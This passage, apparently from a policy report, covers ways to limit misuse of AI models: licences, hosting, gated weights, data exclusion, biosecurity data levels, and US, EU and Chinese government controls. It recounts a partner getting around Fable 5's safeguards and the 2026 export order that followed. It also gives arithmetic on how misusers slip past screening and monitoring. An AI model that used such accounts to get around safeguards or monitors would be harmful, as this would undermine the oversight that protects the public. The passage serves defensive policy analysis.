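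An independent developer may be unable to afford to sue a large company that has broken the licence. Contractor and colleagues suggest that volunteers could publish lists of violations and find lawyers willing to work for free. They also warn that unenforced licences may do no more than make developers look responsible.

#### How many developers use the licences

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted behavioural-use licences by the end of 2023. For their 2025 paper, they examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that almost 650,000 had a licence. Behavioural-use licences accounted for 12.1% and open-source licences for 61.5%. These percentages probably refer to the licensed models, in which case about 79,000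 models, or less than 5% of those examined, had behavioural-use clauses.

The researchers also ran a website that helps developers write these licences. In 14 months, people used it to create 308 licences. Each included ten fixed clauses, and developers could add up to 15 more. They often chose clauses against disinformation, but less often ones about warfare, injury or death. McDuff and colleagues think this is because people find it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm. A developer who copies a popular set of clauses could therefore leave out the one that matters most for a narrow tool, such as a medical risk score.

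Some developers have changed their minds about behavioural-use clauses. Stable Diffusion moved from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source licence and back. DeepSeek prohibited certain uses in the licence for its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions.

These counts measure how many developers use the licences, not how many users comply with them. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for checking compliance as "severely lacking". Scanning published code can reveal whether it includes a particular model, but usually not what people do with the model's output. Large companies may be able to investigate this themselves, but a university team probably can't.

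#### Whom the clauses deter

Licences have the most influence on organisations with something to lose. Companies often have lawyers review a licence before staff may use the software, and Contractor and colleagues expect many companies to obey the restrictions to avoid an expensive lawsuit. An insurer that wanted to use the photo model to check claims, for example, would probably drop the idea if the licence clearly forbade it. A licence is unlikely to deter a stalker who is already prepared to break the criminal law.

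A vague clause may deter honest users more than anyone else. The licence for JSON, a common data format, includes the line "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Contractor and colleagues point out that most people can convince themselves that what they are doing isn't evil. But a careful lawyer might tell a company to avoid the software because nobody can predict what a court would count as evil.

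The photo team would have the same problem if its licence only forbade "harm". A historian might hesitate to locate pictures of a massacre, since her work could lead to someone's arrest. A clause against finding living private people would be less likely to worry her, but it wouldn't cover the insurer. The team would need a specific clause for each misuse on its list and have to update the licence when the list changed.

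Standard wording could make such clauses easier to understand. The 2024 paper recommends it, but accepts that fields such as medicine may need their own clauses. Even standard clauses would conflict with some open-source licences, which forbid extra restrictions. If the photo team built its model on code released under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, for example, it could not forbid particular uses of that code.

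### The settlement that limited Clearview's sales

People harmed by a model sometimes have legal rights that don't depend on its licence. In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union and several community groups sued Clearview AI in Illinois under a state privacy law that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints, which are sets of measurements that identify a face. Clearview had collected billions of photographs from the internet and used them to make faceprints.

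The two sides settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed to a permanent, nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its faceprint database. It also agreed not to sell access to police or other public bodies in Illinois for five years, and to stop giving individual police officers free trials without their employers' approval.

The settlement left most of Clearview's business intact, because the company could still sell to federal agencies and to police in other states. Clearview had already said in 2020 that it would stop serving private companies, and the settlement mainly made that promise enforceable in court. The company could also still sell businesses its matching software without the database. A shop that bought the software would have to supply its own photographs, so it could recognise people it already had pictures of but couldn't identify a stranger.

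The Clearview settlement restricted the developer itself, whereas a licence restricts the developer's customers. It came from a lawsuit on behalf of people whose faces were in the database and who had never agreed to a contract with Clearview. The limit was practical because Clearview hosted its service and could close accounts.

Lawsuits like this one are slow and usually start after the harm has begun. This one took two years and depended on a state law that lets individuals sue over faceprints. Few other American states have such a law. If a stalker used a photo locator to find a woman's home, she might have no similar claim against the tool's developer.

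### Keeping the model on a server

When the photo team hosts its model, every picture passes through the team's server, so the team can check each request instead of relying on users to obey a licence.

The team checks each applicant before opening an account, and it can cap the number of pictures each user uploads. The 1,900 legitimate users label an average of about 32 prints each a year, so a cap of 200 a month would be enough for most of them, and a large archive could ask for more. A police force that wanted to locate 100,000 pictures from a protest within a year would need about 42 accounts, but the cap would not stop a stalker who wanted to locate a single picture.

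The team can also screen pictures before passing them to the model. Archives mostly want to label old prints, so a small program could reject pictures that look recent. Suppose it rejects 95% of recent pictures but also 2% of old prints. It would wrongly reject about 1,200 of the 60,000 prints that archives upload each year, and a stalker who tried 20 recent pictures would still have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

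Suspending an account after three rejections would reduce the stalker's chance to about 14%. The rule would also suspend about 50 legitimate users a year if each uploads 32 prints a year and the program's mistakes are random. That is roughly one a week, so the team could have someone look at the rejected pictures before deciding whether to close an account.

Biological tools need different screens. In Carter and Butchello's example, the host of a general-purpose tool flags requests for designs related to a high-risk pathogen. The host can then contact the user or refuse to answer. If the API lets users fine-tune the model, the host can also screen their fine-tuning data. Carter and Butchello warn that many of these methods are still underdeveloped, so hosts may struggle to catch dangerous requests without blocking useful ones.

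The team can keep a log of requests, which may help it detect misuse, and can revoke a user's access. Contractor and colleagues note that ending a service is easier than suing, which can be slow and expensive. But revoking access doesn't take back answers the user already has, such as the street where a stalker's target lives.

Hosting has running costs and is vulnerable to states, which may be able to order an operator in their territory to hand over its records or give them access.

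#### Gated downloads

A gated download costs the developer less than running the model for users. Hugging Face, for example, lets developers require people to register and accept a licence before downloading a model. Developers can have requests approved automatically or review each one themselves.

Requiring people to request access to a model's weights puts off those who are just curious, and it gives the developer a list of who received the weights. Someone who plans to misuse the model may not want to be on that list. But once a person has the weights, the developer can't cap, screen or log what they do with them. Automatic approval is a weaker safeguard, since anyone who fills in the form gets access.

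Gating may be enough for tools at Carter and Butchello's level 2, but not for a photo locator, because a single dishonest applicant could use it to find any number of people.

#### Protected computing environments

Some researchers need to work directly with a model's weights, for example to find out why it makes certain mistakes. A developer can let them do this on a protected system that prevents them from copying the weights. Health researchers already use similar systems, known as trusted research environments, to study patient records. In OpenSAFELY in England, approved researchers run their programs where the data is held and can take out only results that pass a check.

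These environments typically control who works in them, on which projects, with what data and computers, and what users may take away. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose using them for sensitive pathogen data. If someone trains a model there on the most hazardous data, the environment should also prevent them from exporting its weights.

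An outside auditor could use such an environment to test whether the photo model makes more mistakes in poor countries than in rich ones. She could run the model on as many pictures as she liked and examine its weights, and the team would need to release only her statistics. This would partly answer the complaint that withholding weights prevents independent scrutiny.

A protected environment can stop approved users from taking the model away, but they can still remember what they learn. Results are also harder to check for some models than for others. A health researcher's results are usually tables, and staff can check that none of them identifies a patient. A protein design tool may produce a sequence that is dangerous in itself, so the person checking it needs to be able to recognise the danger.

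Running these environments is expensive, especially if researchers need powerful computers to train large models. Existing ones have handled large-scale data analysis, but not large AI training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to help pay for a shared platform, because small laboratories could not afford to build their own.

### Withholding parts of the model

A developer can also release less than the full model. AlphaMissense's developers published its predictions, EvolutionaryScale released a smaller version of ESM3, and PIGEON's developers released only their code. Unlike a licence, these limits do not depend on users being honest.

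Someone who has only the code still has to find suitable training data and fit the model. Most stalkers couldn't do that, but a company or a government agency could.

Withholding weights achieves less when the training data are public and computing is cheap, as is often true in biology. Epoch AI's *Expanding Our Analysis of Biological AI Models* examined 1,196 models released since September 2024, including general language models relevant to biology. Of these, 23% had open weights, but 46% shared their training data and 58% shared the code needed to run them. Most were small by current standards. Epoch AI concluded that progress in biological AI seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on computing power.

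#### Leaving dangerous data out of training

If a model's abilities depend on its training data, a developer can limit them by leaving some data out. The developers of ESM3 excluded viral proteins from the training data of its openly released version. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

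Both models got worse at the tasks the developers had hoped to restrict. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, ESM3's performance on tests about viruses fell noticeably. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how well different variants of viruses that infect people would survive and reproduce. These results are good evidence that data affect what a model can do. They don't show that a model without the data is safe, because a model that does poorly on a test can still be of some use to an expert.

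Leaving out data can also hinder vaccine researchers, who may need the same abilities. Later training can restore some of these abilities, so leaving out data protects most when the data are hard to obtain. For example, omitting data from virus experiments, which require a laboratory and trained staff, offers more protection than omitting pictures of modern streets, which anyone can collect.

Suppose the photo team trains its model only on old pictures, and a stalker's chance of success with it falls from 30% to 15%. Releasing the weights would then let stalkers find 100 × (0.15 − 0.10) = 5 more people each year, the same as the team's estimate for a public website with filters. But the estimate for releasing the weights would hold only if nobody trained the model further on recent pictures and shared the result.

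#### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Excluding data from one model's training doesn't stop another developer from using it. At a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for deciding which data to control and how strictly. The levels are based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

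| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered by the other levels, which includes most biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on how much each user can download |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals survive, infect different species or escape detection | Confirmed identity, with extra security such as physical login keys |
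| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause illness, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use, and work in a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its known natural forms | Screening in advance, and a trusted research environment with the strictest security |

The names resemble the biosafety levels used for laboratories, but the two systems are unrelated. The proposed rules would cover only newly created data, so data already downloaded would remain available. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a major outbreak, because scientists would then need to share data quickly.

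The evidence for the higher levels is weaker than for the lower ones. The ESM3 and Evo 2 results come from leaving out viral gene and protein sequences, which belong mostly to BDL-1. BDL-3 and BDL-4 mainly cover data that connect a virus's sequence to its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs such data to learn the most dangerous abilities, but they describe the levels as hypotheses to test. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models can learn enough that way.

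Controls on data also need to cover models built with the data. At least 38 models in Epoch AI's database used data from GISAID, which requires users to register. A developer could comply with a registration rule and then publish a model that gives everyone much of the information in the data. This is a good reason to control the export of weights from trusted research environments, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for the most hazardous data.

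If these controls worked, they could make it safer to release models openly, since fewer people would have the data needed to add dangerous abilities to them. But any country with major biological laboratories could undermine the scheme by publishing similar data without restrictions.

### Why narrow tools cannot refuse

Chatbot users usually have to describe their task in words, which may reveal a harmful purpose, and developers can train the chatbot to refuse. A photo locator receives only a picture and returns the same estimate whether an archivist or a stalker uploads it. A hospital risk model receives a row of numbers that don't show whether a doctor or an insurer will use the result.

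A developer could put a chatbot in front of a narrow tool and have it ask users about their purpose. Users could lie, but the chatbot might still stop some careless or impulsive misuse. But if the developer published the tool's weights, people could run it without the chatbot. Any refusal therefore has to come from the people or software that control access to the tool.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as its developers want, transfer poorly from chatbots to narrow biological models. Epoch AI's survey found that, among models with documented safeguards, 95% of the leading language models filtered requests or answers during use, compared with 6% of the biology-specific models. The biology-specific models more often relied on further safety training or on leaving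 out data. Probably only about 17 biology-specific models had documented safeguards, though, so 6% would be a single model.

### How many biological tools have safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, states that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Its source, *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage*, a 2025 announcement by Villalobos and Atanasov, two researchers at Epoch AI, instead reports that "fewer than 3%" of "over 360 models" had safeguards. Both sets of figures amount to about ten models with safeguards.

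Villalobos and Atanasov counted data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and limits on access as safeguards. A model that anyone could download would therefore count as having a safeguard if its developer had evaluated the risk.

Epoch AI's newer survey of 1,196 models found documented safeguards in 3.2%, close to the often-quoted 3%. More than half of the models with safeguards were leading language models. Excluding leading language models, the figure was 1.4%, so 3% may be too high for narrow tools.

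Both surveys depend on what developers wrote down, so they may have missed safeguards that developers kept private. In the newer survey, a language model extracted most of the information from published papers. Researchers checked every safeguard in its output, which would catch false entries but not omissions.

A low percentage isn't necessarily alarming, because many biological tools pose too little risk to need safeguards. Carter and Butchello would let anyone download a tool at level 1. Whether the dangerous tools have safeguards matters more, and the evidence on that is mixed. Villalobos and Atanasov found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. But Chan and colleagues report that the Global Risk Index, which covered 57 advanced tools, found no correlation between a tool's capabilities for misuse and how easily people could get it. If developers restricted tools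 according to their danger, the more dangerous ones should have been harder to get.

### Which limits stop which misusers

A casual misuser acts on impulse, has ordinary computer skills and soon gives up. A determined misuser, such as the stalker in the photo team's threat profile, will spend months on the task and may lie to get access. A state-backed misuser has specialist staff, plenty of money and sometimes legal power over the developer.

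These groups may change as AI improves. Agents may let people with less training run biological tools, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, so developers should rely less on a tool being hard to use. Limits based on a trusted identity or unpublished laboratory data are more likely to last, because an agent can't provide either.

The ratings in the table are judgements rather than measurements, and they assume that the developer applies each limit properly. A developer can combine several limits. The photo team, for example, could host its model, forbid certain uses in its terms, and leave recent pictures out of the training data.

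| Limit | Casual misuser | Determined misuser | State-backed misuser | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural-use licence | Deters some, if they read it | Deters very few | Almost no effect | Legal fees, and honest users who stay away |
| Hosted access with user checks, caps and screening | Stops most | Stops some, but one answer may be enough | Slows large-scale use, unless the state can compel the operator or steal the weights | Servers and staff for as long as the service runs |
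| Gated download with review | Stops most | Stops few, since one approved person can share the file | Almost no effect | Time to review requests |
| Protected environment | Stops nearly all | Prevents most copying, but not misuse of what an approved user learns | Makes theft harder | Secure computers and expert checks on results |
| Predictions only | Stops nearly all, if the predictions don't cover their target | Stops most who can't build a model | Little effect if the state can build its own | No answers to new questions |
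| Smaller model | Stops those who need the missing ability | Stops some, depending on how easily they can restore it | Little effect | Less accurate results for everyone |
| Code only | Stops most | Stops those without data or the skill to train a model | Almost no effect | Outsiders can't easily check the results |
| Dangerous data left out of training | Stops most who need the missing ability | Stops some, while the data remain scarce | Little effect if the state can produce the data | Weaker performance in legitimate research on the same subject |

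## Government rules and orders on who may use a model

Developers choose the limits described so far. Governments can also require developers to assess misuse before release, as the European Union does, or decide who gets access, as the United States did for a few weeks in June 2026.

### The European duty to assess misuse

The EU's AI Act applies some of its heaviest requirements to high-risk systems, many of which are narrow tools. They include software that ranks job applicants, helps decide who qualifies for public benefits, estimates whether someone will reoffend, or identifies people by their faces from a distance.

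Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must estimate the risks of both its intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must reduce these risks until it judges the residual risk acceptable, and test the system against metrics chosen in advance. It must also consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups.

Suppose a company sells a benefits fraud predictor, and its manual tells officials to check every flag before stopping anyone's payments. A busy agency might skip the checks. Under Article 9, the company would have to consider this misuse, and might design the software to withhold the list of flagged people until an official has recorded a check on each one.

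These duties were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that year. They now start on 2 December 2027 for most uses on the high-risk list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. A photo locator for archives isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 9 wouldn't require the photo team to consider misuse by stalkers. If a customer gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, such as screening CVs with a general assistant, the customer takes on the provider's duties. That is fair to the original developer, but it protects people only if the customer knows about the rule.

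The Act also bans a few practices outright. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may use AI to build a face recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, as Clearview did. This ban applies even if a developer has assessed the tool and limits it to approved customers.

#### Rules for the largest models

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, far more than a small photo locator would need. Providers of such models must evaluate and reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

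The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. They must define acceptable risk levels before testing and release the model only if every risk is within those levels. They must also use outside evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed.

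Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for a company to lower its standards as a launch date approaches. But each company chooses its own criteria, and the public sees summaries of the assessments only in limited cases. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed and Meta had not as of January 2026, but the Act binds all four.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the provider up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide turnover if that turnover is above €500 million. Restricting sales would have much less effect on open weights that people had already downloaded.

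### The American orders of June 2026

#### Voluntary vetting

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days and work with it to select "trusted partners" for early access.

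News reports, such as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), described this as a review before public release. Under the order, though, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize compulsory licences.

#### The ban on foreign users

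Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

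*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explained the likely legal basis. Export law lets Commerce tell a single company by private letter that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule for comment. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to limit access to an AI model. Because Commerce relied on export law, it didn't need the authority that the executive order had withheld ten days earlier.

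#### What each side said

Rozenshtein reports the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. In Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the flaw could make a cyber weapon work, and that export controls were a last resort.

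Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, known software flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

The dispute was partly about marginal risk. If Anthropic's results are right, the method gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But officials also needed to know whether a similar method could unlock the model's more dangerous abilities, which the comparison doesn't show. Anthropic's better evidence on this point is that testers, including government ones, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a general way past them. The government published no contrary evidence. Alex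 Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the order.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, did not have to approve a letter like this one.

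Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners from every country, exempting only those with lawful residence in the United States. Commerce didn't explain this difference or identify the military intelligence work that the models would help with. It also didn't explain why it had singled out Anthropic, when the company said that other firms' models could do the same things.

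#### Whether using a model is an export

Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving them a model's weights would probably count, but letting them use a hosted model may not. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

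Commerce could argue that someone who asks a model enough questions can train a copy of it on the answers. But the same rules exempt compiled software, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order, arguing in part that using a hosted model isn't an export.

#### GPT-5.6 Sol and the end of the controls

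On 26 June OpenAI announced its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had planned a general launch, but at the government's request it gave the model to only about 20 customers, all approved by the government. According to The Next Web (2026), no American company had released a leading model this way before. OpenAI said that it sent officials names and they gave feedback (Fortune, 2026). The vetting framework from the executive order did not exist yet.

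OpenAI complied but said this should not become the normal way to release models, since it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. It didn't name the customers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that officials were choosing company by company who got the newest models, without any law, process or oversight.

The government let Mythos 5 return the same day for a small group of security teams and infrastructure operators. Fable stayed offline even though it was the version with more safeguards. A short list of known organisations is much easier to supervise than the general public.

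Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security problems, work on standards for later models, and tell the government about any malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but rejected more harmless programming requests. OpenAI opened Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it (Quartz, 2026).

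### American rules after June

Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. People briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Open models are exempt. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) that the framework was still secret and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

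The exemption for open-weight models makes little sense as a precaution against misuse. A month of testing before a developer releases open weights could prevent a permanent mistake, whereas the developer of a hosted model can still correct mistakes after release. The strongest argument for the exemption is that the best closed models are usually ahead of open ones, so the government would often see a new ability in a closed model first.

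Participation may also be less voluntary than it sounds. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's process. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this threat makes the framework a licensing system in practice. The Center often criticizes the administration, but its argument is consistent with what Kessler said.

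The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, are voluntary and still a draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second version until 15 March 2025, and NIST lists no final version.

The status of export rules on model weights is less clear. In January 2025, under President Biden, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. That May, under President Trump, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule, and many people have since described the rule as rescinded. But on 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement counted as a rule under the law that lets Congress review new regulations. The law firm Pillsbury concluded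 that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. A company that exports such weights without the required licence is therefore relying on the department's statement that it will not enforce the rule.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but does not cover foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

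Under such rules, a Chinese company could let a Brazilian bank use a restricted model through an API, but would probably need a licence to install it on the bank's own computers. Treating the two differently makes sense as a way to prevent misuse, because the company keeps control of a model it hosts, but it would make just as much sense if China mainly wanted to keep its technology from competitors.

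The Chinese Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) rules are still a draft. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The three governments treat hosted use and open weights very differently:

| Rule | Hosted use | Open weights | Status in December 2026 |
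|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Covered | Covered | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU duties for the largest general-purpose models | Covered | Covered | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| US letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Covered | Neither model had them | Lifted on 30 June |
| US framework for frontier models | Covered | Exempt | Voluntary and unpublished |
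| China's draft controls | Exempt | Exempt if already public; simpler licences for others | Draft |

### Whether states or developers should decide

A government may know about threats that a developer can't see. For example, a developer might mistake a hostile intelligence service's front company for an ordinary customer. Unlike a developer, a government also doesn't lose sales when it restricts a model. And a government can bind every developer at once. Otherwise, a careful company may lose customers to a careless one, and people who want to misuse a model can switch to one from the careless company.

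The June orders made little use of these advantages. Commerce restricted one company's models but not similar ones, so the order did little to stop anyone willing to switch. If officials had secret evidence of a threat, they gave outsiders no way to judge how serious it was.

#### Nationality as a test

Nationality is a crude predictor of what someone will do with a model. In the photo team's invented example, 1,900 legitimate users and two stalkers pass its checks. Suppose 40% of each group are foreign, and the government orders the team to exclude them. The team would lose 760 legitimate users and, on average, 0.8 stalkers. That would protect 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 people a year, or about one every six years, and leave about 24,000 prints a year unlabelled. That is 150,000 unlabelled prints for each person protected, the same ratio that led the team to decide against cancelling the release.

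Nationality is more useful for identifying spies, since a country's intelligence officers are usually its own citizens. But that would justify a rule about particular countries, not one that applies equally to a Canadian nurse and a Russian intelligence officer. Spies can also recruit an American to use the model for them.

#### Sudden orders

The June order interrupted the work of people nobody suspected of wrongdoing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that their sales or programming tools might send requests to the models automatically. Companies had to find these connections and work out which foreign employees could use them. Rozenshtein adds that controls on the weights could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

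When Microsoft restricted its face matching service in 2022, it gave existing customers a year to apply to keep using it. A government facing an imminent attack can't wait that long, but it could start by blocking only the dangerous function or new users, and order a full shutdown only if those steps aren't enough.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks. This objection is strong for weights that people have already downloaded, but weaker for hosted models. Anthropic took both of its models offline within hours, so the order stopped people from using them even though it failed to separate users by nationality.

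#### Favouritism and appeals

The Center for American Progress worries that a president could give a new model to his own party before an election and withhold it from the other, or approve one company's model and block a competitor's. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the June letter arrived, so some people suspected that a grudge was behind it. Secrecy makes such suspicions hard to disprove, even if officials acted in good faith.

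Developers also favour some customers, usually those who spend a lot. But someone refused by one company can often try another, while a government can block all legal access at once. Government decisions therefore need stronger safeguards than company decisions.

Some of those who disagree about the June order want similar safeguards. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and let courts review the decision. But Kessler told the committee he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

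Private letters are quick and don't reveal an unfixed flaw to attackers. A law could keep both advantages by letting officials act immediately, show a judge the sensitive evidence in private, and publish their general reasons soon afterwards. For a narrow tool like the photo locator, a developer that knows its users will usually judge applicants better than a ministry. Government involvement can help more where a single misuse could kill many people, or where one careless developer could undo everyone else's precautions.

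#### Use behind closed doors

Rules about public release don't cover what companies and governments do with models they keep to themselves. Amos Toh (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Cyberattacks in the summer of 2026 support his argument. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) describe how badly designed company experiments led to attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models involved had not been released, so a list of approved customers could not have prevented the attacks.

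A government that decides who may use a model may itself be one of the reasons people fear the model. One of the photo team's three threat profiles is a repressive police force, and a state that runs such a force would probably approve it as a user. Microsoft has chosen to bar American police departments from its face matching service. If governments alone decided who could use such tools, a company might no longer be able to make that choice.

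## Monitoring use, withdrawing access and how long a limit holds

The photo team expects about two stalkers a year to get past its checks. It can find them only by watching how people use the model, and what it can do about them depends on how it released the model. Its limits will also lose much of their effect if somebody steals the weights or publishes a similar model.

### What to log

When a request looks suspicious, the team needs to know who made it and what answer they got. It could record the account, the time, the model's estimate, and whether the screening program classified the picture as recent. These records would also show when an account uploads ten times as many pictures as usual, or when someone uses it from two countries on the same afternoon. Either pattern might occur because an archivist has lent out her password.

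The log is a risk to privacy. If refuges use the model to check residents' pictures, a full log would contain the refuges' secret addresses. A hacker could steal the log, and a court or police force could demand it. Objective 6 of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft, which covers the work after release, recommends monitoring for misuse while protecting users' privacy.

The team could delete unflagged pictures at once, record their locations only to the nearest town, and delete the rest of the log after 90 days. But if a refuge reported a stalker in the fifth month after he used the model, the team could no longer find his account. It could ask refuges how long victims usually take to come forward, and set the log's retention period accordingly.

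### From an automatic flag to a decision

The Institute suggests scanning all requests with cheap software and having people check only the flagged ones, to save money and protect privacy. The photo team's screening program wrongly flags about 1,200 old prints a year. If the two stalkers each tried 20 recent pictures, the program would also flag about 38 of those 40. At two minutes per picture, staff would need about 41 hours a year to check the flagged pictures, compared with 2,000 hours to check all 60,000 prints.

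About 97% of the flagged pictures would come from legitimate users, so a flag should only start an inquiry. What the team does next should depend on what its staff find:

- **Warn.** An archivist who uploads one modern street by mistake needs only a reminder of the rules.
- **Suspend.** If someone seems to be sharing an account, the team can close it until the archivist has explained and changed her password.
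- **Report.** If someone uploads several recent pictures of the same woman, the team should suspend him at once, save the records, and have a second person review them before calling the police.

The team needs stronger evidence to report someone than to suspend them, because an archivist suspended by mistake loses a few days' work, while a mistaken report could bring the police to her door. But delay can also be dangerous if a stalker already has a woman's address. If the team can identify her, a stalking helpline may be better at warning her than computer scientists she has never met.

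The Institute recommends deciding in advance who is responsible for responding to misuse, and practising for urgent cases if the risk justifies it. It also recommends that developers give outsiders a way to report misuse, protect those who do, and promise not to sue researchers who look for flaws in good faith. For a small team, the most useful of these measures may be an email address that refuges know about and that someone checks every day.

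The Institute also suggests using red teams to check whether monitoring works. The photo team could give a volunteer an approved account, have her upload recent pictures of her own home, and count the days until someone contacts her.

### When the developer can't see the misuse

In comments on the Institute's first draft, BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that developers often can't monitor misuse. What they can see depends on how they distribute the model:

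- Through its own API, a developer sees some of the model's activity, but perhaps not what it is for.
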